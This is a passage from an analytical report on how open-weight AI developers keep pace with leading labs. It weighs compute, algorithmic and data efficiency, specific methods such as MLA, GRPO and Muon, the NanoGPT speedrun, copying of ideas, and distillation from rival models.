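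A large historical gain in efficiency doesn't show how much better one present-day developer is than another. The switch from LSTMs to transformers made extra compute more valuable. Ten times the compute lowers an LSTM's loss above the minimum by 14%, and a transformer's by 19%. But open developers and leading labs both use transformers now, so the switch gives neither an efficiency advantage. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models seem to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that measure they make no progress.

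### How much of the gain is data

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that tested the effect of data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test themselves. The experimenters took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of the two. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the newest came from a filtered crawl of the whole web.

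In an experiment using 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given score on ten easy benchmarks 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold over six years, much less than the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied. Careful data filtering probably matters less for large models, which can learn from more text of mixed quality. Many of the better designs also made larger training runs possible, a benefit the experiment could not measure.

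Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, also suggests that design alone improves slowly. It estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same.

If much of the progress comes from data, rich labs can buy some of it, much as they buy chips. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which prepare training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, apparently mostly from large AI labs. An open developer with less money has to use public data, make its own or get it from another company's model.

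### Differences between developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption that everyone has equally good methods. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and used each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Their regression is

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

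where y is the score after a correction for guessing and C is training compute. The term δ is the same for all models from one period, so it captures progress that everyone shares. The term ν is the same for all models from one developer, and ε is whatever remains for the individual model.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by e^0.789 ≈ 2.2. A model that got half the questions right would then get 69%. Any of the other effects converts into an equivalent amount of compute by dividing by β. For shared progress between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, the effect is 0.692 and the factor is

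10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) ≈ 7.5

A developer in the last period therefore needed 7.5 times less compute than one in the first period to reach the same score. The same conversion gives each developer's efficiency relative to small developers.

| Developer | Efficiency compared with small developers | Clearly different from them? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | yes |
| Microsoft | 60 | yes |
| 01.AI | 23 | yes |
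| xAI | 13 | no |
| OpenAI | 10 | no |
| Anthropic | 9 | no |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | yes |
| Google | 6 | yes |
| Meta | 5 | no |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | no |

The leading labs don't stand out as more efficient than the companies that release open-weight models. Efficiency varies about as much within companies as between them. Within a single developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and factors specific to each model explain 47%.

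For the very best models, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. They also compared two pairs of models to see what had changed over time. One pair is the best model from the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best from the last, GPT-4.5. The other is two small models that scored just above 15%, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The table shows how much each factor added to the logarithm of the odds.

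| Factor | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among the top-scoring models, scores rose from 30% to 85% while compute grew about 5,000-fold. The growth in compute alone would predict an even larger improvement, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected from its compute and developer. Among lower-scoring models, compute fell 50-fold while scores barely changed, and shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to that reduction. When small developers are included, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold.

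### How well the 80 to 90% figure holds up

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. The regression uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Mertens and colleagues describe as very uncertain. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which was among the largest training runs up to the end of 2025. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.2, which is still most of the improvement.

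A second doubt concerns β. When Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on just the 61 larger models from major developers, β was only 0.467. With that value and the lower compute figure for GPT-4.5, compute contributes 1.3 of the 2.5, or about half. Shared progress becomes much more important, with a factor of

10^(0.799 ÷ 0.467) ≈ 51

instead of 7.5. Sixty-one models are not many, so these numbers are rough, but they are closer to the even split from the Rosetta Stone data.

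Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates. The best remaining model was the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, listed at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That figure appears to count all 671 billion parameters for every token, but DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion for each. The actual figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, only four times as much as Llama 2 70B. DeepSeek-V3 scored 73% to Llama 2's 30%, a rise of 1.8 on the scale in the table, and four times the compute accounts for about 0.5 of that. So for the best open-weight models of this period, roughly three quarters of the improvement came from something other than compute. The error also makes DeepSeek look less efficient in the regression than it was.

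That remainder need not be better algorithms. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models, as used in distillation, among the things their developer effect could include. The 50-fold saving is a clear example. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting parts out of a finished model with 15 billion parameters and training what was left to imitate the original. That second step used 94 billion tokens, so it took about

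6 × (4.2 × 10⁹) × (9.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

which is all the compute that the comparison counts. The original model had taken about 300 times as much, more than Flan-UL2. Someone who already has a large model can make a small one very cheaply, but someone starting from nothing could not have made Minitron 4B for a fiftieth of the compute. Microsoft, the other developer with a factor of about 60, is known for its small Phi models, which it trained partly on text written by larger models.

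The choice of benchmark matters less. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, compute explained 73 to 75% of the best models' performance, and shared progress was worth a factor of 11. Hundreds of the models are versions of the same 211 base models, so the sample has fewer independent data points than models.

A more serious limit is that the data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from parameters and training tokens alone, which misses the compute a reasoning model uses while it works on a problem. They dropped ten such models, including OpenAI's o1. When they included these models, compute was still the largest factor at the top but explained less of the progress. According to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the shift to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. DeepSeek-R1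 and every version of Kimi K3 came out of this shift, so the regression is of little use in explaining how open developers caught up with reasoning models.

Newer data may not answer this question soon. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimates of training compute have become scarce and uncertain since 2024. Developers have also published little about how performance grows with the compute they spend on reinforcement learning.

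### Why catching up takes less compute than leading

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because setting a new record is a different task from matching an old one. A developer that wants the highest score today has to add compute, because its strongest competitors also have good methods. Open developers mostly match performance levels that are several months old, so they also benefit from improvements that have reached everyone since then.

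How much this helps depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose again that the leading labs increase their training compute fivefold a year and methods improve threefold a year for everyone. The best closed model of eight months ago then used 5^(2/3) ≈ 2.9 times less training compute than the newest one. Better methods have since reduced the compute needed to match that older model by another factor of 3^(2/3) ≈ 2.1. An open developer whose methods are only as good as the leading labs' can therefore match it with about a sixth of the compute used to train the newest closed model.

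Algorithmic progress may be faster than threefold a year. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led both studies of past models, reviewed the published estimates and put his best guess at about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with a range from 2 to 50. The table shows the advantage at threefold and tenfold a year.

| Age of the closed model | Compute advantage if methods improve 3-fold a year | Compute advantage if methods improve 10-fold a year |
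|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 8 months | 6 | 14 |
| 12 months | 15 | 50 |

Private tests suggest a lag of eight months, which would thus explain a 6- to 14-fold difference in compute even if open developers' methods were no better than anyone else's. A lag of four months would explain much less.

The faster rate also shrinks the unexplained factor in the earlier comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2.5–6 at threefold a year to about 1.2–4.6 at tenfold. At the lower end, DeepSeek would have almost no efficiency advantage.

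Some estimates of algorithmic progress are higher still. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures only how fast the compute needed to reach an already achieved capability level falls. For each level, it follows the models that reached it with the least compute so far. The weighted average across levels is a 60-fold fall each year, although the median is 16-fold. A rate like this can't serve as the shared rate in the table because it follows whichever developer was most efficient, so it may already include the special efficiency or distillation that the comparison is meant to find.

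A tenfold efficiency gain each year is also hard to reconcile with the experiments. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient. In the data experiment, six years of better designs and better data together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 15. Part of the difference could come from larger savings in larger runs, post-training or synthetic data, none of which the small experiment covered. Epoch AI thinks better data and scale dependence both matter, but is not sure that either can fully explain the difference.

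Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from new methods than those with small ones. Their evidence is stronger than that of Mertens and colleagues, who tested whether compute had become more valuable over time and found a rise that could easily be due to chance. Even if developers with large budgets did gain more, that may be partly because leading labs were scaling up every year and kept the methods that worked in large runs. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale. A developer that can't afford the largest runs might still benefit from some of the ideas leading labs discarded.

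Epoch AI's Ho doubts that large gains requiring no extra compute are easy to find, because researchers would probably have found them already. That argument is weaker if the researchers with the most resources had little reason to look.

The best-known open developers use enough compute to benefit from algorithmic advances that depend on scale. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2.5 with about 450 times the compute used at the 2023 model size for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their 3,360-fold gain. At that scale, Moonshot gets nearly all the benefit of transformers and of balancing parameters against data. It would be at a disadvantage only if newer methods help mainly above 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which none of these experiments came close to testing.

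## Do open developers invent better methods, and does that narrow the gap?

Open developers such as Moonshot can probably use most published methods about as well as a leading lab can. But as Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out, a method narrows the gap only if it helps open developers more than it helps the leading labs. Open developers usually publish their inventions, so the leading labs can use them too.

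Publishing a method doesn't cancel the advantage at once. Suppose an open developer has a tenth of a leading lab's compute and invents a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 2. The gap in effective compute falls from tenfold to fivefold, then returns to tenfold when the lab adopts the method. To close the whole gap this way, the developer would need

ln 10 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 3.3

such methods in use at the same time, none of which the lab had.

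How long a head start lasts depends on the method. A lab can try a new form of reinforcement learning in its next round of post-training, and according to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era. A new architecture usually has to wait for the next pretraining run.

An invention can also narrow the gap permanently if the leading lab had already found an equivalent and kept it secret. The open developer then gains a factor of 2, while the lab gains nothing. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this has happened.

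### What some open inventions save

DeepSeek's best-known architectural invention reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. A transformer produces one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, the model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information it contributes. Each attention head, a part of the model that picks up one kind of relationship between tokens, normally has its own keys and values.

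DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads per layer, and each key or value is 128 numbers long. A standard design would have to store

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers

per token in every layer. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), which it introduced in 2024, stores one shared list of 512 numbers instead, and each head derives its keys and values from that. Another 64 numbers encode the token's position, which makes 576 in total, a 57-fold saving. Other developers had already moved away from the standard design, however. Meta's Llama 3.1 has groups of heads share their keys and values. With eight groups of the same width, that takes 2,048 numbers, only 3.6 times as many as MLA.

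With MLA, one chip can handle more conversations at once, so the model is cheaper to run. That also helps in reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating attempts. MLA does little to reduce the computation in pretraining, because the model processes whole passages at once and doesn't need to store keys and values for later. It therefore probably explains very little of the 2.5- to 6-fold difference in training FLOP between DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

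DeepSeek also simplified reinforcement learning. In an older method from OpenAI, called PPO, a second network, often about as large as the model itself, predicts how well each attempt will go, and training reinforces attempts that do better than predicted. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it used to train R1, drops the second network and compares several attempts at the same problem with each other:

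advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are correct and score 1 while the other six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, so training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

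GRPO saves the memory and computation that the second network would need. The saving is hard to convert into a compute-equivalent gain, because the model still has to generate all the attempts. The method is simple enough for any lab to copy from the paper.

The Muon optimizer has a clearer effect on training compute, and it came from amateur-style speed contests rather than a large company. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) describes how he and his collaborators worked out much of it while racing to train small image classifiers. The standard optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each number in a matrix separately, while Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Any change to a matrix can be broken down into directions, each with its own strength, and a few strong directions usually dominate. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal so that the weak directions also contribute.

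Doing this exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales the change so that no strength exceeds 1, and then uses matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very fast, to transform every strength s five times:

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Directions that start with strengths of 1 and 0.1 both end up at about 0.7. The calculation adds less than 2% to training time, and Jordan found that models needed about a third less data. The idea behind the calculation came from Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who were studying Shampoo, an older optimizer from Google researchers.

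Moonshot adapted the Muon optimizer for large models. In 2025 it reported that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about half the compute. For the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, it added a limit on attention scores, which had been growing out of control. Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5, as the blogger varunneal notes. But Stanford researchers tuned AdamW more carefully and found that the advantage of optimizers like Muon shrank from 1.4-fold at 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion.

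If OpenAI had nothing comparable when it trained GPT-5, Muon could account for up to a factor of 2 in the roughly sevenfold difference between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Muon can't explain DeepSeek-R1's efficiency, because DeepSeek pretrained the underlying model with AdamW.

Newer gains are harder to trace to a single method. Moonshot's 2.5-fold improvement from Kimi K2 to K3, for example, combines changes to architecture, training and data. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* measures one method separately. The model trains first on bundles of tokens, which lets it process more text with the same compute, and then on single tokens. With this method, a model that used 1 billion of its 10 billion parameters per token reached a lower loss than ordinary training in 40% of the time, a gain of about 2.5-fold. Kimi K3 uses about 100 times as many parameters per token, so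 the gain might differ at that size.

### What the NanoGPT speedrun shows

The NanoGPT speedrun, where Muon got its first test on a language model, comes close to isolating the effect of better methods. Every contestant uses eight H100 chips and tries to train a small language model as fast as possible to a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text, which is about as good as the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Contestants can change almost anything except the training text and the test.

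The contest started in May 2024 with code by Andrej Karpathy and others that took 45 minutes to train the model. By early 2025 the record was 3 minutes, and the model needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. The table lists some of the largest steps.

| Date | Change | Time | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 → 31.4 minutes | 1.43 |
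| October 2024 | Muon | 31.4 → 24.9 minutes | 1.26 |
| October 2024 | Several architecture changes, mostly known ones | 22.3 → 15.2 minutes | 1.47 |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention, a software tool for limiting which tokens the model compares | 7.2 → 5.0 minutes | 1.43 |
| 2026 | Large table of short token sequences, new optimizer, many smaller changes | 67.6 → 39.9 seconds | 1.69 |
| October 2026 | Hints looked up in a large text collection | 39.9 → 6.7 seconds | 6.0 |

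Most of the progress came from ideas that contestants found elsewhere. In April, METR (2026) sorted the 77 records set up to March 2026 by where their methods came from. The 36 contributors had cut training time 31-fold, to 1.43 minutes. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted methods made it another 3.0 times faster, and methods invented for the speedrun another 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, the inventions account for only about 14% of the progress. Muon accounts for about half of that 14%, and roughly 19 later inventions account for the rest.

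The speedrun's pace is therefore a poor measure of how fast contestants invent. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is more than sixfold a year, but the same gain is about 1.6-fold a year when counted from GPT-2 in 2019. The contestants began with an old design and quickly worked through years of other people's research. Later they had to rely more on their own ideas, and a third of the records after the first 20 were inventions.

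Some of the gains came from engineering rather than better learning. In *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the estimated savings from changes made in 2025 total 19 seconds for machine learning and 9 for engineering, such as loading data while the chips are busy. Gundlach estimates that savings other than reductions in FLOP contributed a factor of only 1.1 over the whole contest. That looks low, because one software upgrade in October 2024 cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, a factor of about 1.09.

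The gains seem to carry over to somewhat larger models. Jordan used the October 2024 methods to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233, against $576 with Karpathy's code. That made it 2.5 times cheaper, while the small model trained 3.4 to 3.8 times faster at that stage. Gundlach compared training curves at both sizes and found similar gains, also slightly larger for the small model. Jordan doubts that every trick will work on larger models, especially those that impose extra structure on the network.

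Karpathy has since used many of the speedrun's improvements in another project, nanochat. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he reports that a nanochat model trained for about $73 beats GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests, whereas OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2. Some of that 600-fold saving comes from cheaper hardware. Gundlach estimates that the cost of a FLOP fell about 11-fold from 2019 to 2024. That leaves a saving of about 54-fold, or 1.8-fold a year, from better methods, better data and faster software.

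None of this tests whether the gains hold for models as large as Kimi's. Training the small model on 0.73 billion tokens takes

6 × (1.24 × 10⁸) × (7.3 × 10⁸) ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

which is about a ten-millionth of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5.

The latest record is the least likely to carry over. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, used the computers' idle main processors to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists the tokens that most often follow a given sequence. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and other texts that appear a few times in the collection, the loss fell from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19. A loss of 4 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 2%, and a loss of 0.1 means about 90%.

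Brunborg says most of the improvement came from ordinary phrases, so the method does more than recognise famous books. But the model is looking up text rather than learning faster, and a lookup table may not help much with a new mathematics problem. Excluding this record reduces the contest's total speed-up from 400-fold to 68-fold.

### Copying ideas from the leading labs

Most open developers don't need to invent a method if they can find out how a leading lab did it. After OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, several other developers released reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. They had clues to work from. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI had published research on scoring the individual steps of an answer and had hired Noam Brown, a reasoning specialist. By mid-2024, every major lab was publishing research on giving models more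 computation while they answer.

The leading labs can copy just as quickly. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. DeepSeek took four months to release R1, but the comparison is uneven because a finished product takes longer than a working experiment.

A second example comes from biology. In late 2020, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. DeepMind had released only a high-level description, so the team knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention and predicted a structure directly from the sequences of related proteins, but didn't know its exact architecture or training methods. DeepMind published those on 15 July 2021, the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

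RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Ho estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. This estimate assumes the academics' 64 V100 chips ran at their ordinary 16-bit speed. If they used the chips' faster matrix units, the figure would be about four times higher, and RoseTTAFold would have taken more compute than AlphaFold 2. So the academics clearly saved research effort, because they knew what would work, but they may not have saved any training compute.

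Copying can make an open developer nearly as efficient as a leading lab but not more efficient. If methods improve threefold a year and a developer copies each one four months late, it is always behind by a factor of

3^(4/12) ≈ 1.4

With an eight-month delay, the factor is 2.1.

Ho has other reasons to doubt that copying is enough. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, during which the leading lab would move further ahead. In one economic study of how much firms gain from each other's research, a 10% increase in research by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3%. Market value isn't directly comparable with compute, but Ho considers the effect too small to offset a tenfold gap.

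### Whether having less compute makes developers more inventive

A developer with few chips has a strong reason to look for methods that need less computing power. It may also take more risks, because it loses less than a leading lab does when a training run fails. Ho cites MLA and GRPO as examples of good research by developers in this position.

Nathan Lambert has come to think that Chinese developers get more out of their money. In their conversation *Open models recap*, he and Florian Brand of Prime Intellect suggest several reasons. Brand describes teams of 200 or 300 researchers, mostly in their mid-twenties, who concentrate on making one model good and avoid side projects. Lambert recalls a Kimi engineer telling him that it helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier. Lower pay could also explain some of the difference, in which case the developers are cheaper to run rather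 than better at research.

Some of Chinese developers' apparent efficiency could come from extra compute. Brand and Lambert both think these developers have much more compute than they had for their previous models, partly through smuggled chips and chips hosted in other countries. Chinese developers also have far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can use a larger share of their chips for research and training.

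The leading labs have large advantages in research too. They can test more ideas and test them closer to full scale, which matters most for improvements that depend on scale. They also pay more: junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for living costs, Ho estimates that the leading labs pay about twice as much. He also points out that OpenAI and Google produced modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and thinks the labs with the most compute probably innovate faster.

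That record of major inventions is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers may not have needed much compute to come up with the ideas, and OpenAI and Google employed many of the best people at the time. But it counts against the idea that scarce compute alone makes open developers more inventive. The documented open inventions are useful refinements with gains of about twofold or less at large scale.

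### What it costs to find a new method

Muon shows that outsiders can find a valuable method without much hardware. A record run in March 2026 used eight chips for 1.43 minutes, which costs less than a dollar at the rental prices used earlier. Most of the cost is people's time. In July, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth $2,400 at $150 an hour. At that rate, halving the training time would take 69 steps and about 1,100 hours, or roughly $170,000. METR considers its estimate very uncertain.

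Testing an idea at a more realistic scale is far more expensive. A trial with 1% of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 would take about 65,000 hours on an H100 and cost $100,000 to $200,000. One trial costs about as much as all the work needed to halve the speedrun time, and most ideas fail.

When AI agents do the research, compute becomes the main cost even for small models. METR gave agents continuous access to 32 H100 chips to improve the March 2026 record, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most attempts. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, but after the first few thousand dollars, human researchers would have achieved more with the same money. METR thinks its agents ran more experiments than necessary, so compute's share of the cost could fall.

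Agents run by Prime Intellect beat the human record in a version of the contest limited to the optimizer, using about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compared 18 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Kimi K3 closed 52%, about as much as Claude Opus 5, so open developers can use a capable agent of their own for this kind of search, though they still need chips to run the experiments.

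### Many small experiments as one large search

The speedrun's contributors work independently, but together they search for better methods much as a large lab would. They don't need to synchronise their computers, so they avoid the main problem with pooled training. Different people, and increasingly their AI agents, also notice different things. METR describes how Station, an AI system built by Dualverse AI, found that the training code had been ignoring one of its settings for months. Some effort is wasted, because contributors usually publish only what worked and others may repeat their failures.

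It would be misleading to call this a large pool of compute. Suppose contributors ran 1,000 trials for each of the 77 records, and every trial was as long as the original 45-minute run on 10 billion tokens. The total would be

77 × 1,000 × (7.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP

or about a tenth of what Kimi K2.5 took. The actual total was probably much smaller, since later runs used far less text. What the contributors mainly supplied was skilled work and a variety of ideas, so their contribution belongs with better methods rather than with compute. Stockfish is closer to the opposite case, because most of its volunteers supply only compute.

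However, a new method saves much compute only when someone with a large cluster uses it. If Muon halves the compute that pretraining needs, Moonshot saved about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a run the size of Kimi K2.5's, ten times the generous estimate for the whole search. A leading lab that adopts Muon for a run ten times as large would save ten times as much.

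## How much do open models gain from the leading labs' own models?

The third explanation for how open developers keep up is borrowing. A developer can build on another company's released weights, or distill that company's model by training on its answers. Either way, the developer benefits from computation that doesn't count towards its own training compute.

### Building on released weights

The cheap chatbots of 2023, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, borrowed in both ways. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much such models had learned. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but on tests of knowledge and skill the models closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the imitation data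 covered well. The models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. This helps explain how Vicuna got 92% of ChatGPT's score from a grader that looked only at its answers, a year before open-weight models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo on benchmarks.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers needed better base models more than they needed more imitation data. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have since pretrained their own base models. Smaller developers still depend on other companies' weights, as Prime Intellect did when it built INTELLECT-2 from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The leading labs don't release the weights of their best models, so the top open developers can borrow from the labs mainly through the models' answers.

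### How distillation works

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and keeps the useful answers. It then trains a weaker model, the student, to predict those answers token by token. The term originally had a narrower meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to all possible outputs. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the finished text, which carries less information than those probabilities.

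A student can learn a skill this way with far less computation than reinforcement learning would take, because someone else has already paid for the failed attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 100 attempts. With GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is

0.99⁸ ≈ 92%

and the model then learns nothing from that group. It needs 100 attempts on average to produce one correct answer. If each attempt takes 5,000 tokens, that is 500,000 tokens, whereas a teacher that can solve the problem needs only 5,000. The teacher's answer also gives the student something to learn at every token, while reinforcement learning gives it one score for the whole attempt.

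Developers can also train their own models on answers from the leading labs' models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical academic project from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model further on these examples.

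In a newer form, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores each token by the probability it would have given that token. This corrects mistakes the student actually makes. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities, so it generally has to run the teacher itself. Customers of closed models usually can't do that, although they can have the model score each attempt as a whole.

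### What distillation saves

DeepSeek tested distillation by training Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
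| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The 32B student's margin over guessing was 80% of R1's, while the 1.5B student's was only 19%. Even the smallest student did well on MATH.

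Epoch AI's Anson Ho compared these students with models that hadn't learned from R1. Without a teacher, a model needed several times as much pretraining compute to reach the same GPQA score, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach the same MATH score. Ho suspects that this large difference reflects the tests more than distillation, so he looked for evidence on a wider range of skills.

In one of Ho's examples, the fully open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which for models of equal size means a sixth of the compute. Distillation was only part of the training method, so Ho treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. His other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5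 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

Ho calls this evidence patchy. He guesses from it that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A developer that cares about only a few skills can save much more compute.

### Savings that leave out most of the compute

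Some published figures are far higher than Ho's. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, a study from the computer maker Lenovo, report that distillation was over 2,000 times as compute-efficient as ordinary training for a model with 8 billion parameters. Their ordinary model is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

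The distilled model is a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Wani and colleagues count 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for R1 to write the answers and 0.3 × 10²⁰ for the student to learn from them. DeepSeek started from Alibaba's pretrained model, so the 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train that model counts toward both the distilled and the ordinary version. On this count, the distilled version took about 0.05% more compute. Including the 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train R1 brings its total to 5.7 × 10²⁴, more than three times as much as for Qwen3-8B alone.

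Wani and colleagues also assumed 750 tokens per example, while Ho's figure is about 5,000, and counted all of R1's parameters for every token, although R1 uses only 37 billion per token. These errors partly offset each other, and correcting both lowers the estimated compute for distillation from 8.5 × 10²⁰ to 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The study is better evidence that a little distillation can greatly improve a finished model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 30% on GPQA and 10% on AIME. After training on R1's answers, it scored 49% and 50%, ahead of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

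Whether distillation counts as a better algorithm or as hidden compute depends on the question. In estimates of effective compute, it appears as higher efficiency, A. But it is closer to hidden compute, because distilling a rival's model only helps a developer that is behind in some respect, while a better optimizer helps any developer, including one in the lead.

However, adding all of the teacher's training compute to the student's would overstate the compute behind the student, because the teacher is trained once and any number of students can then learn from it. On the corrected figures, training R1 took about 13,000 times as much computation as writing the 800,000 examples. The saving is real for someone estimating what it takes to follow a leading lab, but it would mislead someone asking whether DeepSeek has better methods than Anthropic, who should take it out of A.

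### When the teacher grades the student

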